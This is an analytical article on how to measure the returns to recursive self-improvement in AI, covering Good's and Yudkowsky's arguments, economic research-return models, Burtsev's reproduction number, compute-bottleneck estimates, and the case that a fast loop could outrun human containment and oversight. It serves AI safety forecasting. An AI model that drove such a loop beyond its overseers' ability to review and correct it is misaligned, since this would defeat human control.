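# Measuring the returns to recursive self-improvement in current AI systems

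## What are returns to self-improvement, and why measure them in today's systems?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then help more. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1959. AI companies now plan for it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on its returns, meaning how much a gain in AI capability adds to the next gain when other inputs, such as staff and chips, stay fixed.

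A made-up example gives the idea. Suppose an AI system improves itself by 10 points on some scale, and the improved system then finds a further gain of 8 points, then 6.4, with each gain 80 percent as large as the one before. The total never passes 50 points, however long the loop runs. If each gain is instead 1.2 times the previous one, the tenth gain alone is worth about 52 points, and there is no ceiling. The AI improves itself at every round in both cases. Only the ratio differs, and nobody yet has a settled value for it in real systems. (The exact threshold depends on the units in which one counts capability and research output.)

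A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers against data until the outputs improve. Compute is computing power, meaning both the chips and the amount of calculation they do. Developers usually start with a base model, which only predicts how a text continues, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. A scaffold is the code, prompts and tools around a model that turn it into an agent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, consists of bug reports from real software projects, and a model passes a task if its fix satisfies the project's own tests.

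AI systems can improve AI at several of these points. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold in minutes without changing the model. A model can write training text for itself or another model. An agent can also look for a training method that gets more capability out of the same compute. Such a method takes far longer to test, but it carries over to every later model.

### Good's argument and the missing number

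Good gave the best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and the next improvement may be harder to find. His conclusion needs something like what the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis in 2010, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's argument does not establish this premise. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026),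 a survey of how writers since Good have described the loop, quotes Chalmers's thesis.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", his term for how much smarter systems become when the work of smart systems goes into building them. He illustrated the idea with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Its growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction grows exponentially if k is above 1 and fades if k is below 1. Enrico Fermi's pile ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until his team shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was that slow because a small share of the neutrons arrive late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same k on their own, the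 output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

So we need to know both the multiplication factor and how long each round takes. This applies fairly directly to AI, where a round of scaffold editing takes minutes and a round of training a large new model takes months.

Yudkowsky then reviewed evidence on how large the returns might be, and found that it was mixed. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only linear gains in rating, which looks like sharply diminishing returns. Better algorithms improved ratings much more. Deep Rybka 3 reached a rating of 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing speed that Deep Blue had needed for around 2,700. Under Moore's law, Intel put exponentially more money and researcher time into successive generations of chips, but the chips' power doubled faster than the investment did. In human evolution, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo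 sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so further improvements do not seem to have become steeply harder for natural selection to produce. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all of these cases, and that it would be a mistake to pick one case as the model for AI. He wanted causal models that could account for all of them.

None of these cases contains the loop itself, though. Chess programs did not write the next chess programs, and Intel's engineers had the same kind of brain at the end as at the beginning. Yudkowsky imagines that human engineers, who double the speed of computers every 18 months, start running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and computer speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He did not offer this as a forecast, because physical limits exist and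 chips may get harder to design. But a trend measured while the researchers stayed the same is a poor guide to what happens once they improve.

### Millidge's proposal: measure it in small models

By 2022, machine learning had produced evidence that Yudkowsky did not have. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, gathered some of it on the forum LessWrong in *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* and asked readers for more.

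The firmest results were about scale. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's error from its compute and data. They all show strongly diminishing returns, with each further improvement in performance requiring ever more compute. Millidge took this as evidence that scaling up existing models would not by itself produce a rapid takeoff. That seems right, but scaling laws describe only how performance improves with compute, while recursive self-improvement depends on how much the resulting capability helps the next round of research. Millidge acknowledged part of this gap, noting that it was unclear how much a lower error would help a system obtain more compute.

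Millidge drew a more useful lesson from the regularity of scaling laws. Their coefficients stay nearly constant across many orders of magnitude, so researchers can use small training runs to predict the results of large ones. If returns to self-improvement were equally regular, researchers could estimate them in small, harmless models and predict how far self-improvement would go in more capable systems. This depends on the returns being regular, and Millidge allowed in a footnote that they probably vary with the level of intelligence.

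The direct measurements did not exist yet. Several papers from 2022 had shown language models improving through self-training, in which a model generates answers using an enhanced method, such as reasoning step by step or criticising its own drafts, and then trains on the results. This process can be repeated, but Millidge knew of no work on how much each round adds. He guessed, with 65 percent confidence, that the gains shrink. He had even less to report on AI that designs better AI methods. Researchers had tried automated searches for network designs and for better training procedures, but none of the methods these searches found had come into widespread use. He also asked for scaling laws for self-play, in which a system learns by competing against itself, and for agents that plan ahead.

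### One term, several meanings

In 2026 staff at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, complained that the term recursive self-improvement had become confusing. Some people use it for any feedback in which a model's capabilities help make better models. Others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or a system that improves with no people involved. *When AI builds itself*, written in June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, takes the strictest view. It reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Clark has elsewhere distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in AI companies' productivity.

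Recursive self-improvement is already happening under the loosest definition but has not begun under Anthropic's. The choice of definition does not change the strength of the feedback, which is the quantity to measure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore focus on self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth in AI capability that speeds up even when outside inputs such as staff or chips do not grow. Full automation does not guarantee this, because progress at a laboratory with no people could still slow if good ideas became scarce faster than its AI researchers improved. By their rough calculation, the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but it is getting stronger.

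### Why the answer matters, and why early

The main reason to care about the returns is that a fast loop leaves little time to find and correct mistakes. If systems quickly go from slightly above human ability to far above it, containment, human review, and trial and error stop working, because the first serious failure may occur in a system that nobody can control anymore. If the loop is slow, developers can find failures in one generation of systems and fix them before the next. Millidge also described an intermediate case, where containment holds for a while and researchers get a few attempts.

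Chan and colleagues describe an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers produce more code and experiments for people to check, and if each generation of models is a bigger jump, each decision has higher stakes. Legislation and worker retraining don't speed up to match. Automation could also narrow the gap, since AI systems leave extensive logs and can help with the checking. Anthropic has already had a mild form of this problem, with human code review becoming a bottleneck as its staff began to push more code. Favaro and Clark also worry that the rare misbehaviour of current models could compound as models build their successors.

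Many people close to the work share the concern. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample leans towards people interested in the question, because some of the 182 researchers invited were found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark gave odds of more than 60 percent that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

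If he is even roughly right, there is little time left to measure the returns. Fermi's calculation was valuable because he had it before his team laid the 57th layer of uranium, where he expected the pile to go critical. An estimate of the returns that arrives after AI progress has taken off would be too late to serve as a warning. Ho and Whitfill (2025) warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that companies may use their best systems for AI research before deploying them in the wider economy, so progress could speed up before most of the world knows.

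### What "near human level" means

Measuring returns early means measuring them in systems below or near human level at AI research, but it is hard to say whether current systems fit that description. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can verify mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Two months earlier, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous prize problem.

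Such systems are not yet superhuman AI researchers across the board. When Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper, the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the improvement. By Anthropic's own account, Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains well behind them at choosing what to aim for. AI research may be harder for these systems than mathematics partly because a proof checker can verify every step exactly, while the only test of a training idea is often an expensive experiment with a noisy result. Williams leaves open whether the ability behind the Riemann proof extends far beyond mathematics and code.

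To do AI research, people or agents have to come up with ideas and rank them, design and run experiments, and work out what the results mean. A system can be far better than any human at one of these tasks and poor at another, and the slow tasks then limit the overall speed. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, the research would go at most ten times faster. So a system's performance has to be judged task by task.

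The forecaster Ajeya Cotra has suggested an overall test that does not depend on averaging scores, which is whether removing the AI systems from a field would slow it more than removing all the people. In Cunningham's survey, the point at which this becomes true is called "parity". "Supremacy" comes later, when removing the people would make the field more productive. AI research in late 2026 is clearly short of supremacy, since people still choose the problems and directions. Whether it has reached parity is harder to say, because no company is going to stop all its researchers from working in order to test it.

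### Indirect and direct evidence

Most of what researchers know about the returns is indirect. They infer the strength of the loop from how much effort past progress took, how fast capabilities are rising, or how much time engineers believe AI saves them. For example, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses a recent METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Even a perfect estimate of this kind would give the size of only one gain, while the returns depend on how that gain compares with the next.

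Researchers can measure these returns directly by letting a system improve itself or its successor, holding the other inputs fixed, recording the gain, and repeating. Ho and Whitfill think experts disagree about an intelligence explosion mainly because strong evidence is lacking and the historical data are flawed, so they call for experiments. A research group can afford many rounds of self-training on a small model, or of an agent editing its own scaffold, but very few organisations can afford even two rounds of training a frontier model. The cleanest measurements therefore come from the cheaper loops, which least resemble the one people are worried about.

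## What quantity has to be measured?

In an AI system that improves itself, the counterpart of k in Fermi's nuclear pile is the size of each capability gain divided by the size of the previous one. Yudkowsky matched three views of the future to three ranges of k. A k below one corresponds to an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for this view is that most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so w units of work produce an improvement of only log(w). Reinvesting that improvement gives log(w + log(w)), which is hardly larger. Starting from 1,000 units, the first round yields 6.908, and the second and all later rounds yield 6.915 to three decimal places.

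A k of about one, or slightly more, is "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. An "intelligence explosion" needs a k well above one from fast returns alone, such as an AI rewriting its own software or acquiring more existing chips, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky added in a footnote that he intended no argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent, so the nuclear pile illustrates why k matters but is not evidence about its value in AI.

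k is also hard to measure in AI, because there is nothing like a neutron to count and the answer depends on the scale used to score capability. Most quantitative work on AI uses a related quantity from economics, which is expressed in percentages.

### The research equation

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed a simple equation for how fast a field makes progress. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If better methods halve that compute, A doubles. By their figures, the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

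The equation makes the rate of new improvements depend on the number of researchers, L, and on the efficiency that the field has already reached:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the improvement per unit of time and δ is a constant. The exponents are elasticities, so if λ is 0.5, one percent more researchers produce about half a percent more improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains both exponents in economists' terms. λ is at most one because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". β is above zero because researchers find the easy ideas first, an effect called "fishing out".

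Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is δ · L^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises. Each one percent rise in efficiency lowers it by about β percent, so β measures hardening, the rate at which further improvements become harder to find. A field can keep its growth rate constant only by adding researchers quickly enough that L^λ rises in step with A^β. On such a steady path, λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, and therefore

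r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L) = λ / β

This ratio is the return to research effort. It is useful because both growth rates can in principle be observed in the historical record, even when λ and β cannot be observed separately.

### Closing the loop

So far AI is only the product of the research. Cunningham and colleagues add two links to close the feedback loop. Higher efficiency makes models more capable at the same training compute, and more capable models increase research effort. Research effort is a single quantity that combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute, and it replaces L in the equation. Let v be the percentage rise in capability from one percent more efficiency, and u the percentage rise in research effort from one percent more capability.

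As an invented example, if λ = 0.5, β = 0.5, v = 0.4 and u = 2, a one percent rise in efficiency has two effects. The direct effect, through the exponent 1 − β, is 0.5 percent more new improvement per month. (The monthly improvement can rise while the growth rate falls, because A is now larger.) Through the loop, capability rises by 0.4 percent, which raises research effort by 0.8 percent and, in turn, new improvement by another 0.4 percent. In total, new improvement rises by 0.9 percent.

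That is just short of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. The growth rate is new improvement divided by existing efficiency. Efficiency went up by one percent and new improvement by only 0.9 percent, so the growth rate fell. Had u been 3, new improvement would have risen by 1.1 percent, and growth would have sped up with no extra staff or chips. The condition is that the total elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency exceeds one:

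(1 − β) + λ · u · v > 1

At exactly one, growth is exponential at a constant rate. Taking 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β turns the condition into a product of three factors:

(λ / β) · u · v > 1

The first factor is r, the return to research effort. The second is the response of research effort to capability, and the third is the response of capability to efficiency. In the example, the product of the three is 0.8, while the total elasticity is 0.9. The two numbers always fall on the same side of one, but they generally differ, so it matters which one an estimate refers to.

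Cunningham and colleagues consider u the hardest factor to measure. It is easy to confuse with uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises a person's research output compared with working without AI. The loop depends on u, which measures how much more research gets done when a slightly better model replaces the current one. A company could have a large uplift and a u near zero if its current model already does everything in research that the next one will do.

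Researchers can use any reasonable capability index, as long as they use the same one for both u and v. There is no agreed scale for capability, and both factors depend on the scale, but the effects cancel in their product. For example, suppose we replace every capability score with its square. One percent more efficiency then raises the score by twice as many percent, so v doubles. Each percent of score is worth half as much research effort, so u halves.

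A more serious problem is that combining people, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort, assumes that they all run into diminishing returns at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues accept this assumption because it lets them apply the record of human research to AI. It would fail if, for example, AI researchers were very good at tuning existing methods but poor at inventing new ones, since they would then use up the improvements they could find much sooner than that record implies.

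The condition also concerns only the capabilities that are useful for AI research, so efficiency could accelerate without any acceleration in the abilities that matter elsewhere in the economy. It leaves out the revenue from better models, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wider loop could sustain an acceleration even where the software loop alone could not.

### The special case of full automation

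Much of the debate is about whether r is above one and doesn't mention u and v. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasoning for leaving them out. Once AI systems do all the research, running them one percent more efficiently allows one percent more copies on the same chips, and so one percent more research labour. The product u · v is then one, and the condition reduces to λ > β, or r > 1. While people still do an essential part of the work, u · v will usually be lower, and an r somewhat above one isn't enough.

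Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through this case with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of running it. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts 1.5 months, and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both versions, but progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the one before. Tripling the papers needed corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and a 50 percent increase to about 1.71.

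The copies in this model never get smarter. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on improving their own intelligence. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that the number of copies depends on how efficiently a model runs, but the existing estimates of r, whose central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, come from data on how efficiently models train. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for the two. Deriving the condition r > 1 from training efficiency requires assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the capability gains, which Chan, Winter and colleagues themselves call potentially questionable.

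### Burtsev's reproduction number

Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, arrived at the same threshold with a model that more closely resembles the reactor. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), capability, x, is the logarithm of how much cheaper it has become to complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The speed of progress is the product of three terms: baseline productivity, which reflects staff, money and chips; a term that shrinks as the easy improvements run out; and the boost from AI. The boost depends on capability at an earlier time, because an improvement has to go into a new system before it can help with research.

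Burtsev then asks what happens to a small extra improvement. It makes later research more productive by an amount a, per unit of x, if nothing gets lost on the way. Only a share χ (chi) survives review, testing, training and deployment. Meanwhile the extra improvement has used up some of the easier discoveries, which lowers productivity by the hardening rate σ (sigma). The reproduction number compares the two effects:

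R = χ · a / σ

If R is above one, the extra improvement leads to a larger one later. If R is below one, its effect dies away.

The share χ does not measure autonomy. It can be high in a laboratory where many human reviewers check and adopt AI-written work efficiently, and low in a fully automated one where most of the output fails the tests.

This is the same condition as before if x is the logarithm of A. The speed of x is then the growth rate of A. In the Jones equation, that growth rate falls by β percent for each one percent rise in A, so σ equals β. The loop through capability raises the growth rate by λ · u · v percent for the same rise in A, so χ · a equals λ · u · v. Burtsev's R is therefore λ · u · v / β, the product of the three factors. With the invented numbers above, R is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

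Burtsev's version also covers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose that in each of two laboratories, one unit of improvement leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 units in the other laboratory. Neither laboratory would amplify its improvements alone, but one unit in both leads to 1.1 units in each. An estimate from inside one company could therefore be below one while the figure for the whole field is above one.

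### What delay changes

The delay, τ (tau), does not appear in R, so it does not affect whether an extra improvement grows, but it limits how fast. Burtsev shows that when R is above one, adding research capacity pushes the growth rate of the extra improvement towards a ceiling of ln(R) / τ. With R = 1.2 and a delay of six months, the ceiling is about 36 percent a year, so the extra improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double however many researchers the laboratory adds. With a delay of one month, it could double in under four months.

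Ord gives delay an even larger role. In the continuous equations, which ignore delay, a constant total elasticity above one makes A reach infinity at a definite date. If every trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, A stays finite, because only a finite number of trips fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential. In Forethought's accelerating case, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into eight months. If no doubling could take less than a month, the speed-up would end after the third doubling, and efficiency would then double once a month. It would still rise about a thousandfold in the first year.

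Ord calls the time taken by one round of the loop its "generation time". He estimates that it ranges from seconds for redesigning a scaffold, to months for a better method of pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training), to decades for a new chip-making technology. He suggests requiring companies to report it. A doubling time can't replace generation time, because it depends on both how long a round takes and how much the round achieves.

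### Two meanings of "above one"

Both k and the total elasticity have a threshold at one, and people say "returns above one" for either, even though k can be above one while the elasticity is below it. Suppose a system's capability goes from 100 to 110 to 120.5 in two rounds of equal length. The gains are 10 and then 10.5, so k is 1.05. But the growth rate has fallen from 10 percent to 9.5 percent. Capability rose by 10 percent and the gain by only 5 percent, so the elasticity is about 0.5.

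The table shows what other second gains would imply, after the same first step from 100 to 110.

| Second gain | k | Growth in second round | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 | 7.3% | −2.3 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 9.1% | 0 |
| 10.5 | 1.05 | 9.5% | 0.5 |
| 11 | 1.10 | 10.0% | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 10.9% | 1.9 |

Any elasticity above zero gives a k above one, but an elasticity above one requires k to exceed the factor by which capability has just grown, which is 1.10 here.

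The word "fizzle" has the same ambiguity. Yudkowsky's fizzle levels off at a ceiling. In Forethought's fizzle, the number of AI researchers goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 and never levels off. It counts as a fizzle only because each doubling takes longer than the last. In another Forethought example, where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. The meanings also differ at the threshold. In *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, Millidge described returns of exactly one as "steady linear growth", whereas an elasticity of exactly one gives exponential growth.

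The reactor analogy applies to k. Even in a nuclear bomb, where k is well above one, the elasticity is only one, because the number of new neutrons is proportional to the number already there. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition than k above one, because it requires the growth rate itself to keep rising.

Much of the confusion comes from the choice of scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two steps in the example are 0.095 and 0.091, so k is 0.96 and both measures put the returns below one. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the same programs have improved exponentially. Saying that gains are growing or shrinking therefore means little without specifying the scale and the length of a round. Algorithmic efficiency has an advantage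 here because it is measured in units of compute, where a doubling has a definite meaning.

### Why speed is a poor guide

Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that a system has crossed the threshold. In his model, doubling the baseline productivity of research speeds up hardening and feedback equally, which makes progress faster without changing R.

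Feedback below the threshold can also make a large difference. Suppose staff and chips grow at a steady rate. With constant elasticities, the loop multiplies the resulting steady growth rate of efficiency by 1 / (1 − R). If R is 0.8, efficiency grows five times as fast as it would without the loop. Progress would be very rapid, and much of it would be due to AI, but growth would begin to slow if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

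In one of Burtsev's simulations, which use illustrative parameters, R never reaches one, but the feedback still cuts the time to a very high level of capability from 96 years to 74. But if a system has only just crossed the threshold, with R at 1.05 and a delay of six months, an extra improvement takes at least seven years to double, which is too slow to notice on a benchmark chart.

In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction in terms of work, meaning the amount of computation done. Sunehag counts something as recursive self-improvement only if each system in a sequence can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor. Progress can speed up in calendar time without meeting this condition. Developers and coding agents recorded 7.38 billion changes on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2026, more than five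 times as many as a year earlier, and some of this code ends up in the training data of new models. The next model then arrives sooner because more work goes into it, even if each improvement takes more work than the last.

On fixed hardware, this criterion gives the same result as the economists' condition. In Forethought's accelerating case, work per doubling falls even though every doubling takes more papers, because each paper takes less computation as the AI researchers become more efficient. The three doublings use 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months of computing. The two criteria give different results when hardware is growing, which it has been throughout the period for which there are data.

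### A condition that can lapse

The quantities in these formulas can change over time. Cunningham and colleagues treat the elasticities as values at a point in time, and note that acceleration today could turn out to be a temporary growth spurt. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that r must eventually drop below one because AI will run into computational and physical limits, though no one knows how far away those are.

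In Burtsev's model, a system can cross the threshold and later fall back below it. He supposes that any given approach to AI has a limit, which he sets at x = 1. In his main example hardening is 2 / (1 − x), so it is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 four-fifths of the way there. If the feedback χ · a stayed at 3 throughout, R would be 1.5 at the start, 1 a third of the way to the limit and 0.75 at the halfway point. The system would keep the capability it had gained. A new architecture or training method could then move the limit outwards and raise R above one again.

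Ord also argues that returns measured over a finite range cannot show whether a process runs to infinity, because that depends on its behaviour at every level of capability, including levels no one has reached. Data can, however, show whether growth is speeding up now. A single estimate of R shows this for one level, but telling whether R is rising towards one or falling away from it requires estimates at two or more levels.

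## What do past research inputs and outputs imply about the returns?

Researchers can estimate r, the return to research effort, by dividing past growth in algorithmic efficiency by past growth in research effort. If efficiency doubled every year while research effort doubled every two years, r would be 2.

Nobody records efficiency or research effort directly. Most studies estimate efficiency from how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. For research effort, some studies count published papers or their authors, and others combine the staff and computing power of AI companies. The same progress can give an r of almost 2 with one measure of effort and slightly less than 1 with another.

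### Chess programs and other software

The best data come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) presents work by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers measure how many rating points each change adds. Extra computing time also raises the rating by a known amount, so the researchers could convert each gain into the computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above one remains possible.

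The data for other fields are much thinner. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho compared an average rate of progress over several years with growth in the number of authors. A single average cannot show whether efficiency rose faster when more people worked on improving it, so they started from a wide range of plausible values for the returns and narrowed it with one data point per field. The central estimates all exceeded one: 1.4 for vision (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, and 1.1 and 3.5 for the other two. Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess result. The same kind of calculation gives only 0.25 to 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, so research on software seems to have unusually high returns.

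In their Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from these figures. They argued that the figures leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better scaffolds, which might double r, and new abilities that do not show up as efficiency, which might double it again. This gave a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical progress happened while researchers were getting more and better hardware. These adjustments are reasonable guesses, but nobody has measured any of them, and the final range has 1 near its middle.

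### Two estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways. When they measured research effort by counting papers on language processing, their central estimate was 1.89, with a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. This is the most favourable evidence for an r above one. But published papers are a questionable measure of the effort behind commercial models because they leave out computing power and much of the work inside companies.

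Their other estimate requires four numbers and uses OpenAI's inputs from November 2022, when the company released ChatGPT. The growth rates are continuous annual rates, so a quantity with a rate of 1.1 triples each year.

- Algorithmic efficiency grew at 1.1, or threefold a year.
- Compute spending grew at 1.3, or about 3.7-fold a year.
- Staff grew at 0.85, or about 2.3-fold a year.
- Compute has a weight of 0.67 in research effort, which leaves 0.33 for staff.

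Ho and Whitfill estimate the weight on compute from OpenAI's budget. If a company divides its money sensibly, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which gives compute a share of 59 percent. Counting only research staff and including their equity raises the share to about 75 percent, and Ho and Whitfill use the midpoint, about 67 percent.

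Growth in research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is half the estimate from papers. Cunningham and colleagues get a similar answer from rounder numbers. They assume that efficiency, staff and experimental compute each triple every year, which makes r exactly 1.

The r of 0.96, just below the threshold of one for self-sustaining acceleration, describes a period in which both inputs grew. If AI systems took over all the research and the number of chips stayed fixed, one percent more efficiency would allow one percent more AI researchers, but no extra compute for experiments, so research effort would rise by only 0.33 percent. The product u · v is therefore 0.33, which lowers the total to 0.96 × 0.33, or about 0.32. Even the estimate from papers falls to 0.62. On these figures, progress would slow down after full automation.

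### Would a shortage of compute stop the loop?

That calculation assumes that labour and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when staff become one percent more expensive relative to compute. A value of one gives the factor of 0.33 above. If the value is above one, plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce compute, and the condition returns to r > 1. If it is below one, fixed compute caps the speed of research, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are.

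Epoch AI researchers had raised this objection using an elasticity estimate of 0.7 from US manufacturing. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) calculated that if labour and compute matter equally today, an elasticity of 0.7 would cap AI progress at about 6 times its current pace. A value of 0.5 would cap it at twice the current pace, and 0.83 at 32 times.

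Davidson thought a cap below 10 was implausible because superhuman researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, fix bugs before they waste a run and look for gains that need little compute. A washing machine factory has few comparable options. The manufacturing studies also cover modest changes in the number of workers, not workers who become smarter or think faster. He settled on an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which would leave the early stages of an acceleration largely unaffected. He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI could achieve a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware.

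In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data on wages, headcounts, compute prices and training compute from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed with the relative prices of the two. As compute became much cheaper relative to labour, companies spent a growing share of their money on it. This is expected when inputs replace each other easily, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58.

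They then replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because a realistic test of a new idea may need more compute as those models grow. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still shifted their spending towards compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, but if they did, a constant number of human researchers could have produced one already.

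Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The version with raw compute has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of the largest models to the regression should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely.

Research compute is the weakest number in both versions. Whitfill and Wu had one reported ratio, for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and the estimate of −0.10 reflects only how headcount moved with prices. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. That would make experimental compute nine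 times final training compute rather than a third of it. The −0.10 estimate is therefore weak evidence for a hard limit.

### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Davidson's most important argument is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Labour and experiments then grow together, so fixed hardware does not imply a fixed limit on research progress.

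One objection is that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models, so a company with a fixed number of chips can't run more of them when better algorithms make the largest models more capable too. Davidson replied that large experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down as it should have if those experiments were the bottleneck.

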